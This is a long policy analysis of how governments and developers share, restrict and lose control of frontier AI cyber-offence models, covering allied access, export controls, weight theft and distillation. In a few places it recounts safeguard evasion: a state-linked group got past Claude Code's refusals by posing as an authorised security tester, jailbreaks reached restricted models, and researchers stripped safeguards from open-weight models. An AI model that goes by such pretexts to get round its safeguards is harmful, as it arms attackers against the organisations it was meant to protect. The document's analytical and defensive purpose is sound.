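The danger added by giving defenders an AI tool depends on what attackers already have. Attackers were using cheap open models in the autumn, so giving a utility an ordinary hosted model to search for old keys would have helped attackers very little. Giving the same utility a model that can discover unknown flaws and write exploits is riskier, because a thief who took over its account would gain an ability that most criminals lacked. The NCSC's November findings therefore support spreading basic tools widely and quickly, but give much less support to releasing the strongest models in a hurry.

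### When emergency access is justified

Emergency access to a sensitive model makes most sense for an organisation that faces a particular threat, can act on the results, and can't get them another way. For example, suppose attackers are breaking into power companies through unknown flaws. A similar regional company that wrote some of its own control software could have its engineers search that code the same night and start repairs the next day. A rural hospital with one technician and only commercial software would benefit less, because the technician can't repair the software and would mostly have to leave the problems the model found to someone else.

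The usual checks for joining a programme such as Daybreak may take too long in an emergency. A developer could admit the power company after a quick identity check, perhaps with confirmation from the company's regulator, and finish the full vetting within two weeks. During that time, the model should examine only systems that the company has proved it controls. A simple way to prove control of a server is to place a code from the developer on it.

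Limiting each organisation to using the model on its own computers would matter because some impostors will get through. If a developer admits 1,000 organisations in a hurry and 1% are impostors, ten attackers have the model. The limit means they learn far less about other people's systems than they would with unrestricted access. They could still copy widely used software onto their own computers and search it for flaws, so the developer would also need to monitor requests and be ready to close accounts.

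The developer can also restrict the model's functions. During the autumn attacks, a company would have benefited from a model that reviewed settings, looked for exposed keys and suggested repairs, but few companies needed one that wrote working exploits. When an exploit is needed to prove that a flaw is real, the developer or a government laboratory could write and run it, then tell the company only the result.

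Emergency access should also end automatically, for example after 30 days, unless the organisation shows that it is still under threat and is using the tool for repairs. Otherwise the developer may end up with hundreds of partly vetted partners whom nobody wants to remove. Partners should report flaws as they find them rather than waiting until their access ends.

### Sharing findings instead of the tool

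For an organisation like the rural hospital, it's usually better to share the tool's findings than the tool itself. A government agency or a software maker runs the model, confirms the flaw and sends the hospital a patch or a short instruction. If 3,000 hospitals use the same appointment system, one capable team can search it once, and each hospital needs only the update. Giving all 3,000 the model would create 3,000 accounts to protect and perhaps thousands of copies of the same report.

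The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, has for years scanned the internet-facing systems of organisations that sign up, free of charge, and sent them regular lists of weaknesses. A stronger AI model could improve those lists without the recipients using the model themselves.

Sharing findings has its own problems. A scan from outside can miss a bad setting deep inside a network, so the organisation may need to let the team in, and some will refuse. CSIS also wants general patches to be open source, but it treats flaws that need a custom repair separately. An old pumping station with its own equipment, for example, may need an engineer on site no matter who runs the model.

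Whoever collects the findings holds a list of ways into thousands of unrepaired systems, and has to protect it. They can reduce the danger by storing as little as possible, deleting details once a fix is in place, and sending each organisation only the findings about its own systems.

Those coordinating fixes also have to decide whom to tell first. Before the Spectre and Meltdown processor flaws became public, Intel reportedly told several large customers, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but not the US government. Intel had a practical reason to tell some customers early, because it needed to test its fixes with companies that used its processors. A public clearinghouse would find such a choice much harder to defend unless it had published its rules beforehand. For example, its rule could be to first tell those who can write the fix, and then the operators of the most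 exposed critical systems.

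## Access for allies and other countries

A government whose companies have the best AI model for security work can limit it to domestic use, share it with selected allies or let everyone use it. The US order of June 2026 treated Britain and France the same as China and Russia. That affected American security too, because American banks deal with foreign banks every day and run much of the same software.

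A theft from Bangladesh's central bank illustrates the danger. In February 2016, hackers broke into the bank's computers in Dhaka and sent 35 payment orders, totaling $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held some of Bangladesh's dollars. The New York bank stopped most of the orders, but the hackers got it to pay out $101 million without having to break into any American system.

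### What sharing does for the owner's security

A government that limits a model to domestic users has fewer accounts to protect. Its spies may also benefit, because foreigners without the model are slower to fix the security flaws that spies want to use. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that US agencies were testing Mythos for espionage as well as defence. This may have made them less willing to share the model, though officials haven't given that as a reason.

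If the owner shares the model with allies, a German bank can find a flaw in software that American banks also use, but each new partner adds accounts that someone could steal to gain access to the model. Opening the model to everyone helps defenders whom no government would think to include on a list of approved users, but it also gives attackers access on the same day.

Suppose an American bank is connected to 20 foreign banks. Each has an independent 2% chance a year of a break-in that spreads to the American bank. Sharing the model creates a 5% chance that someone steals access to it and uses it to break into the American bank. These numbers are invented.

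| Choice | Yearly chance of a break-in at the American bank |
|---|---|
| Keep the model at home | 33% |
| Share it, and the foreign banks halve their risk | 22% |
| Share it, and the foreign banks cut their risk by only a tenth | 34% |

In this example, sharing is worthwhile only if the foreign banks can act on what the model finds. If they halve their risk, the owner could accept up to an 18% chance that stolen access leads to a break-in, but only up to 4% if they cut their risk by a tenth. So an owner should consider a partner's ability to repair its systems as well as its loyalty.

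### European banks ask for Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The UK's AISI tested it that month, but euro-area governments had no access, and no European bank was a launch partner. In late April the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, called on the EU to demand access. It argued that European banks couldn't realistically test their defences against an attacker with Mythos unless they had the model too, according to The Next Web's *Europe's finance chiefs want Mythos access to defend their banks*. The European Central Bank asked euro-area banks how they were preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

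Switzerland's financial regulator, FINMA, disagreed. It warned that giving banks broad access immediately could endanger the financial system, because their security teams might not be able to handle everything the model found. The Bundesbank was probably right about large banks with their own programmers, and FINMA was probably right about many smaller banks.

Anthropic wanted to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so already in Project Glasswing. The White House objected, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. One of officials' two main concerns was misuse, since Mythos can write exploits. This concern was reasonable, because unauthorised users had got into Mythos soon after its limited launch.

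The other concern was capacity. The Decoder reported in *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* that presidential adviser David Sacks and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing power than its competitors and would have to wait for more. They presumably feared that new users would slow the model down for the government. Officials also doubted that there were enough secure facilities or enough monitoring for a larger group.

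Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" (Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). Glasswing had about 200 members by early June, so a shortage of computing power can't have been a lasting obstacle, although Anthropic may have added capacity in the meantime.

Euro area finance ministers discussed Mythos in Brussels on 4 May but reached no agreement. They complained partly about fairness, because the NSA was already using the model and the US Treasury had asked for access to find flaws in its own systems.

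### ENISA's lost place and Britain's request

In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes a negotiated agreement, but an ENISA source told Agence Europe that nobody had confirmed the access, and the two sides still had to settle how to keep the model secure. The order of 12 June then made any such arrangement illegal without a licence.

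Keir Starmer, Britain's prime minister at the time, had officials lobby the White House for an exemption over the weekend after the order, but a source close to President Trump told *The Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. American officials said they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than for one country. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* adds that they had reportedly wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models completely while they assessed them, and had not meant to target Britain or Europe.

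If that was the aim, exempting Britain made little sense for Fable 5. A jailbreak would work just as well in Britain, and Anthropic couldn't tell which users were British. The argument against an exemption is much weaker for Mythos 5, because officials could have checked a short list of British organisations. Two weeks later they allowed access for more than 100 companies and institutions, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The exemption covered foreign employees, so a British engineer could use Mythos 5 at an approved American company but not at a British bank.

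The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had lost "the most advanced AI in the world". The loss probably did less immediate damage than his statement suggests, because Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days. British officials had more reason to worry that the country could later lose access to a model that hospitals or the armed forces had used for years.

### The G7 and Five Eyes meetings

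The order became a main topic when the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, met in Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. Andrea Renda of the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, told Fortune (2026) that the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset". Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the shutdown to the 2008 financial crisis and warned about relying on a single provider for critical services.

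France's president, Emmanuel Macron, promoted a "trusted partners" scheme that would give other countries access to advanced American models. Diplomats discussed it with Lutnick over dinner but hadn't settled whether the partners would be countries or companies, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*. If France were a partner, its government could probably choose which French hospitals got the model, but if the partners were companies, American officials could approve a French bank and refuse its competitor.

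In their joint statement, the leaders told finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to study how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). Macron expected progress on access within weeks. The administration lifted the June order before the end of the month, which made the issue much less urgent, and the G7 does not appear to have published a standard for access since.

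Home affairs and security ministers from the Five Eyes countries met in Sydney on 25 and 26 August. They promised to work with industry on "enabling timely access to frontier models", according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026). They also discussed which characteristics of a model might call for extra government scrutiny, and compared lessons from national exercises in which officials rehearse an AI crisis.

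The exercises may be the most useful part, because officials who have practised together at least know whom to call. The promise of access is weak because the ministers set no deadline, named no models and didn't say what would happen in an emergency. In addition, the US Commerce Department handles export licences, and it doesn't answer to any of these ministers.

Six days after the meeting, on 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI the model to test, although it had given it to comparable American organisations. This was the first time AISI had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

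Anthropic has not explained the decision publicly. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, British officials fear that American developers are following the administration towards protectionism. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London think tank, expects more refusals because Washington sees its lead in AI as a security asset. But one company's refusal doesn't establish a policy. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its launch a few days earlier, and it tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

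Leaving out AISI still reduced outside testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, CAISI. If he's right, leaving out AISI also makes American customers more likely to get a model with a weakness that nobody has noticed.

### What allies can use

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, for defensive work only, after a three-month wait. The order was in force for only 18 days of that time. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* attributes much of the delay to negotiations over the nature and scope of the access. By the time ENISA could begin testing, Mythos 5.1 had been out for more than a week.

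The clearest public account of allied access dates from that month:

| Users | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| The public and businesses abroad | Fable 5 since 1 July | The Commerce Department can reimpose controls |
| ENISA | Mythos 5, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra | No Mythos 5.1 |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra before release | No Mythos 5.1 before release |
| NATO | A place in Project Glasswing | Version and permitted uses not public |

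Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had already received GPT-5.6-Cyber. The EU therefore had a strong alternative while it waited for Anthropic, but the model came from another American company that the same officials could restrict.

Allies might do worse under a second order than under the first. The law firm HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. With that information, the company might be able to block foreigners and keep serving Americans. In June, American customers also lost the models and pressed for their return. Allies couldn't count on that pressure if only foreigners lost access.

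### Radar and the atomic bomb

In September 1940 a British team under the scientist Henry Tizard brought some of Britain's most valuable military secrets to the United States, which was still neutral in the Second World War. The most important was the cavity magnetron, a device that produced powerful short-wavelength radio waves and made it possible to fit good radar sets into aircraft. Britain had invented the device but could not build enough of them under German bombing.

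Tizard's team handed over the secrets without first agreeing what Britain would get in return. The Americans refused to share a bombsight that the British badly wanted. But they set up a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that designed about 100 radar systems, and American factories produced magnetrons in huge numbers. By sharing the invention, Britain got far more radar than it could have made alone.

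Britain and the United States later worked together on the atomic bomb, as Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt had agreed in Quebec in 1943. In 1944 the two leaders agreed that cooperation would continue after the war unless both countries agreed to end it. They kept both agreements secret. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and on 1 August 1946 President Harry Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act, which stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country. Senator Brien McMahon, the Act's sponsor, later said he hadn't known what Roosevelt had promised.

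The law's supporters had a real security concern. Early in 1946 the public had learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May had confessed to passing on atomic secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who had come to the American bomb laboratory at Los Alamos with the British team, confessed in 1950 to much more serious spying.

But the act came too late to stop these leaks. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own and tested one in October 1952. The United States restored close nuclear cooperation with Britain only in July 1958, after the British had shown they could make a hydrogen bomb too.

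ENISA and the Five Eyes governments can learn from this that a leader's promise is fragile if it doesn't bind the officials or legislators who can end the cooperation. The case also suggests that an ally gets better terms when it has something to offer. Britain has no frontier model, but AISI's skill at finding jailbreaks is useful to American developers. It would be much harder for an ally to build its own model, as Britain built its own bomb after the McMahon Act. British scientists had helped design the American bomb, while few countries today have the computing power and staff to build a model like Mythos.

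### Vaccine exports in 2021

During the Covid-19 pandemic, governments restricted exports of vaccines that their allies urgently needed. From 30 January 2021, the EU required vaccine makers to get permission before exporting doses. AstraZeneca had delivered far fewer doses than the EU expected, and officials wanted to know where the rest were going. The European Commission also tried to use an emergency clause that would have put controls on the Irish border, but withdrew the plan within hours after protests from Dublin, London and Belfast.

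By 24 March the EU had approved 380 vaccine export requests, covering about 43 million doses, and refused one. The refusal came from Italy, which blocked 250,700 doses that AstraZeneca wanted to send to Australia, where there were very few cases at the time. It got attention worldwide, although it involved less than 1% of the doses. Most buyers could still get their vaccines because the EU decided case by case. Lutnick's order instead stopped everything until officials approved an exception.

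India's restrictions did more damage. The Serum Institute of India was the main early supplier to COVAX, an international programme that bought vaccines for poorer countries. As infections rose in India in late March, the government held back most vaccine exports. COVAX had expected up to 90 million doses from the institute in March and April. By the end of May, COVAX was about 140 million doses short, and the institute didn't resume deliveries until late November.

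India had a strong reason to restrict vaccine exports, since it was recording about 400,000 new cases a day in early May 2021. Each dose it exported was one that an Indian didn't get, whereas a hosted model can serve an American bank and a French one on the same day. The US government would face a choice like India's only if computing power were so scarce that foreign users slowed down American defenders, which is why the argument about computing capacity in the spring was important.

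In July 2021, COVAX agreed to buy 110 million doses from two Chinese companies, Sinopharm and Sinovac. COVAX was short of vaccines for several reasons, including a large shortfall in supply from India.

### Has anyone switched?

Critics of the June order warned that foreign customers would move to home-grown or Chinese models. The open letter from security professionals mentioned the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which anyone could download. So far there is little evidence that governments or large customers have left American providers because of the order.

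In late June, while the restrictions were still in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice*. On 7 July, the European Commission published a plan for AI and cybersecurity. Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026) describes the plan as mostly recommendations that rely on negotiated access to models such as Mythos. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, kept negotiating until it gained access.

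European governments are also spending on alternatives. Britain has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers, and the EU plans large computing centres. But both projects were under way before the order, which at most strengthened the case for them. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian AI company Cohere told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain if they did, but the prediction fits what governments have done so far.

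Eighteen days was too short for most organisations to replace an important system, and companies that add a second supplier rarely announce it. The effect could therefore appear later, when contracts come up for renewal. A second order would probably make more customers switch than the first did, because they could no longer treat the first as a one-off. Chinese open-weight models are an obvious option for customers who want a model that no government can switch off.

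### Ways to share

The owner of a model can help an ally without giving it an account, by sharing patches or test results. The two countries can also test a model together or agree to accept each other's reviews (mutual recognition).

| What the owner shares | What the ally gains | Main risk to the owner | If sharing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool | Can search its own systems | Stolen accounts | The ally loses the ability at once |
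| Test results | Knows what attacks to prepare for | Details that help attackers | Old results soon go out of date |
| Patches | Safer software | Attackers can study the patch | The ally keeps the fixes |
| Joint evaluation | Experienced staff and a say in the tests | Leaks about unreleased models | The ally keeps its staff and methods |
| Mutual recognition | Faster decisions and less repeated testing | Relying on the ally's mistakes | Each side must do its own tests |

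Patches are the easiest to share and should go to almost everyone. They don't help with software a country has written for itself, so an ally with its own military or tax systems still needs either the tool or a trusted team that can bring it. Joint evaluation suits allies with skilled testers. Britain and Australia signed a memorandum in May to share information on AI risks and testing methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). But neither country owns a frontier model, so both depend on developers for models to test.

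Mutual recognition saves the most time, but it can spread one country's mistake to all the others. Aviation authorities had largely relied on the American review of Boeing's 737 MAX. After a second crash, in March 2019, China grounded the plane on the 11th and the EU on the 12th, but the United States waited until the 13th. European officials then insisted on doing their own review before letting it fly again. Countries that accept each other's AI reviews should keep enough experts to check a surprising result and retain the right to decide for themselves in an emergency.

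In return for access to the tool, an ally could agree to log every use, register its staff and cut off a suspicious account within minutes. Omran Sharaf, a senior official at the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partners should apply similar controls together "rather than having something that gets imposed". The owner could promise that in an emergency it would suspend public access first and keep a short list of allied cyber agencies connected unless it suspected one of them. Suspending access in that order would have been possible for Mythos 5 in June, and it would have let allied defenders finish repairs they had already begun.

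### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who had become British prime minister by September, wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on rules for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that he was presenting Britain as an honest broker. On 30 November he named the proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four aims:

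- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered its expertise to other countries.

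None of the four aims gives an ally the right to use a model. The third would help with testing, since a developer that accepted it would find it harder to exclude every foreign institute. Fast incident reporting could also have helped in June, when allied governments learned of the jailbreak only after the order. But the G20 works by consensus, so any member, including the United States, China and Russia, could block the agreement or weaken it until it required very little.

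Britain also has little power to make developers let AISI test their models. They can still refuse because Britain will seek an international agreement before passing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said after the Mythos 5.1 report that an institute in that position "has no teeth". A British testing law could require a review before a model went on sale in Britain, but a developer might respond by launching there later than elsewhere.

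### Poorer countries

Most poor countries do not belong to the G7 or the Five Eyes, although the African Union has been a member of the G20 since 2023. Anthropic planned to extend Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, which would leave out most of the world. Chatham House warns that a trusted partners scheme for a few countries would add to fears of a security gap between those with access and those without.

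Access to the tool would not close that gap on its own. A central bank with three security staff, like a small hospital, would benefit more from patches, free scans and help with repairs. Some organisations also run old software that its maker no longer updates, and they need money to replace it.

Wealthy countries have a selfish reason to pay for poorer countries' access, since weak security in one country can expose banks in another. In 2016, thieves used the poorly protected systems of Bangladesh's central bank in Dhaka to order transfers from its account in New York. Without this help, poorer countries will probably take whatever they can get, as COVAX did with Chinese vaccines. A free Chinese model could be a sensible choice for a ministry that wants to check its own code, but the ministry's staff would still have to fix the flaws the model found, and they might have no one to warn them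 about flaws that richer countries had already discovered.

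## Copies that cannot be recalled

A developer can cut off a hosted model's users by refusing their requests, but it cannot switch off a copy of the weights, because the copy runs without the developer's involvement.

Even a very large model is easy to copy. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). At half a byte per weight, a common compressed format, the model takes up about 1.4 terabytes. That fits on one large hard drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in just over three hours. Running the model is harder because it takes at least a server full of expensive AI chips, so most people who want to use a model this big rent the computing power or pay a company that hosts it.

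### Six ways to lose control

| What happens | How the developer finds out | What it can still do | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone resells or steals accounts | Odd sign-ins, unusual requests | Close the accounts | Minutes per account, days for a whole network |
| Someone breaks in through a supplier | Monitoring, or a warning from outside | Cut the connection and replace passwords | Hours to a day |
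| An insider abuses their position | Access logs, tips from colleagues | Remove access and call the police | Minutes to remove access, often months to notice |
| A thief takes the weights | Very large transfers, or a copy appearing elsewhere | Warn governments and software makers, ask websites to remove copies | Warnings within hours, but no recall |
| A rival trains a model on the answers | Bulk requests from many similar accounts | Block the accounts and reveal less of the model's reasoning | Hours to weeks, but the rival keeps the answers |
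| The developer publishes the weights | It knows already | Restrict its own hosted version | No recall |

In the autumn attacks, some criminals reached hosted models through accounts bought from illegal resellers. An account holder can also lie about who they are. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) describes how a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations in 2025. The group got past the safeguards by posing as a security company doing authorised tests. Anthropic estimated that the tool did 80–90% of the hands-on work. The company spent ten days working out how far the operation went, and closed accounts as it found them.

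A developer's suppliers can give attackers another way in. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). The agents found paths into sales, human resources and IT systems, according to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026). The agents reached salary details and some internal messages.

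Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said nobody had accessed model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking its rules for outside researchers, which Cathedral denies. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026) adds that Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company closed the access the same day.

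The intrusion is weak evidence of how well Anthropic protects its weights, because a company can keep them on separate systems with much stricter security. A spy could still use salary records and staff messages to choose whom to bribe or deceive. One unnamed source claimed that a China-linked group gained access to Mythos, but nobody has publicly reported that the group took the weights.

Insiders are harder to detect because they have legitimate access to the building and network. TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026) reported that an OpenAI engineer was arrested on 9 October, accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. A recording of a meeting could reveal a company's plans, but it isn't a copy of a model, and OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model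 weights.

An insider can go unnoticed for more than a year and a half. In an older case, Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about AI chips and data centres in May 2022, and Google didn't catch him until December 2023. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

A model's large size helps protect it from theft. If a developer limits data leaving the systems that hold the weights to ten megabits per second, a thief would need about 13 days to extract 1.4 terabytes, which gives the security team time to notice. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had started limiting outgoing data in this way. No theft of a leading hosted model's weights has been publicly confirmed, though a careful thief would try to keep it secret.

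A developer can do little after a model's weights leak. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within about a week someone posted them on a public forum. Some websites removed copies at Meta's request, but people had already downloaded the files and kept sharing them.

### Imitation

A rival can copy a model by distillation without having its weights. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded in October 2026 to what it called industrial-scale attempts to distill Claude. The company stopped users from altering the history of a conversation, which made the model's reasoning harder to extract, and separated its older and newer models more strictly.

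People disagree about how much distillation matters. In July a White House official, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of "large-scale, covert industrial distillation". But *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, by then at OpenAI, who doubted that distillation could explain how well Moonshot's Kimi K3 performed. Ball's doubt deserves some weight because his employer had good reason to blame distillation.

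Imitation may also work better for some abilities than for others. Kimi K3 ranked near the top in general tests but did much worse at writing exploits, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation may be the reason. This is plausible because an imitator can't collect answers the original model refuses to give. If so, a good safety classifier slows copying as well as misuse.

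### EternalBlue and WannaCry

The US government has lost control of a hacking tool before. The NSA had an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows file sharing. The agency reportedly relied on it for about five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools and offering others for sale, and the NSA then reportedly warned Microsoft.

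| Date in 2017 | Event | Days since the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft publishes a fix | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya, another malicious program, begins to spread | 105 |

The warning gave Microsoft's customers a month to protect themselves before any criminal could download the exploit. Without it, every Windows computer with the flaw would have been open to attack in April, and Microsoft would have had to write and test a fix while attacks were under way. WannaCry could not use EternalBlue to infect a computer that had the update.

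Many organisations didn't install the update in time. England's health service had sent its hospitals alerts about it in March and April, but WannaCry still forced them to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The government later put the cost at £92 million. Some hospitals also ran Windows XP, an old system for which Microsoft gave the fix only to customers who paid for special support. Microsoft made that fix free once the attack had begun. The damage could have been much worse, but a security researcher, Marcus Hutchins, found a web address that worked as an off switch for WannaCry and registered it the same day.

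Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya had no kill switch. It combined EternalBlue with stolen passwords, so it could spread from an unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. The White House estimated the damage worldwide at $10 billion. The US and British governments blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russia for NotPetya. By their account, two hostile governments had used EternalBlue, a tool built by the NSA.

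The NSA's warning was useful but late. In 2019 the security firm Symantec reported that a Chinese-linked group had been using versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. The group may have captured them when the NSA used them in an attack. An owner can lose a tool without knowing it, so it should warn software makers as soon as it suspects a loss.

A stolen AI model would be harder to deal with than EternalBlue, which relied on one flaw that one update fixed. Someone with a stolen copy of a model like Mythos 5 could keep looking for new flaws. The developer's best response would probably be to run its own copy on the most widely used software and report everything it finds to the software's makers, since the thief is likely to find many of the same flaws. As in 2017, this would only help organisations that install the fixes.

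### How far behind open-weight models are

Most copies of powerful models are in circulation because a developer chose to publish them. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first matched its score on an index of general ability. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, but it was 93 days behind. Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, was 177 days behind.

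Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can finish. At the rate closed models were improving, the best one could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as the best open model could. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but its estimate is close to the others. Developers may have stronger unreleased models, which would make the real lag longer.

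The lag in hacking has been harder to measure. In July, UK AISI estimated it at four to seven months. That month, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack called The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In a separate test of 41 flaws, it never wrote an exploit that let an attacker run any code they liked, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

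Kimi K3.1 Pro solved far more exploit-writing tasks than Kimi K3 in Moonshot's own test, though Moonshot says the model is still behind the best closed models. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares it with a model that Anthropic launched 148 days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's engineers noticed K3.1 Pro getting better at exploiting flaws during training, although they hadn't set out to teach it hacking. According to Maier, they traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. They removed both before publishing the weights and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

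To see what difference this made, they tested the released model against a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model got the source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its own on the target. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) gives Moonshot's results for other models as well:

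| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts removed 9.5 percentage points of an improvement of about 57 points, or roughly a sixth. An attacker could recover some of that by trying more often. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks within five attempts. The true figure would be lower, because the model would probably fail some tasks however often it tried.

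Anyone with the weights can also train the model further and restore the removed material. How well the removal holds up depends on what knowledge remains in the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered dangerous biology material out of the data from the start of training, and their small models then resisted 10,000 steps of retraining meant to restore it. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt.

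Hacking is a harder case because so much of it is ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at. Someone who retrains the model starts with a system that already solves four-fifths of the tasks. The removal might delay a criminal with little experience of training models, but it probably wouldn't do much to stop a government or a skilled group. If Moonshot has kept the uncut version, a thief could also take that.

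The removal was still better than relying on refusals alone. Uren cites research from May 2026 showing that people can quickly strip the safeguards from open-weight models, and Kimi K3's safeguards hadn't stopped the British and American testers from using it for attacks. Teaching a model something takes more work than stopping it from refusing. Moonshot also published the comparison, and Maier suggests that other developers could be asked for the same figures.

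Moonshot says it doesn't want open-weight models to extend what AI can do in cyberattacks. Its rule is that K3.1 Pro should remain behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The rule is sensible, but it depends on closed models staying ahead, and Moonshot used its own test to check whether K3.1 Pro met it. Outsiders can now test the released model, but not the version without the cuts.

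### What export controls can do after publication

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at certain chokepoints, mostly the things people need to run or improve the model.

| Chokepoint | What a government can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Limit how many copies people can run, and slow the training of new models | Stop someone who already has a suitable server |
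| Cloud computing | Make providers check their customers and refuse some of them | Control providers in other countries |
| Hosting | Make companies remove the files or stop selling access to the model | Delete copies that people have downloaded |
| Services | Stop companies from selling updates, support or extra training | Remove the model or what users have learned |

Chip controls work slowly. They may affect which models China can train in two years, but they do nothing about an attack this week, and a small group of criminals needs only one server to run a model. Just Security expects export controls to gain time and complicate a rival's progress, but not to decide who leads in AI. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* points out that a trained model is a file, whereas chips are heavy and come from only a few manufacturers.

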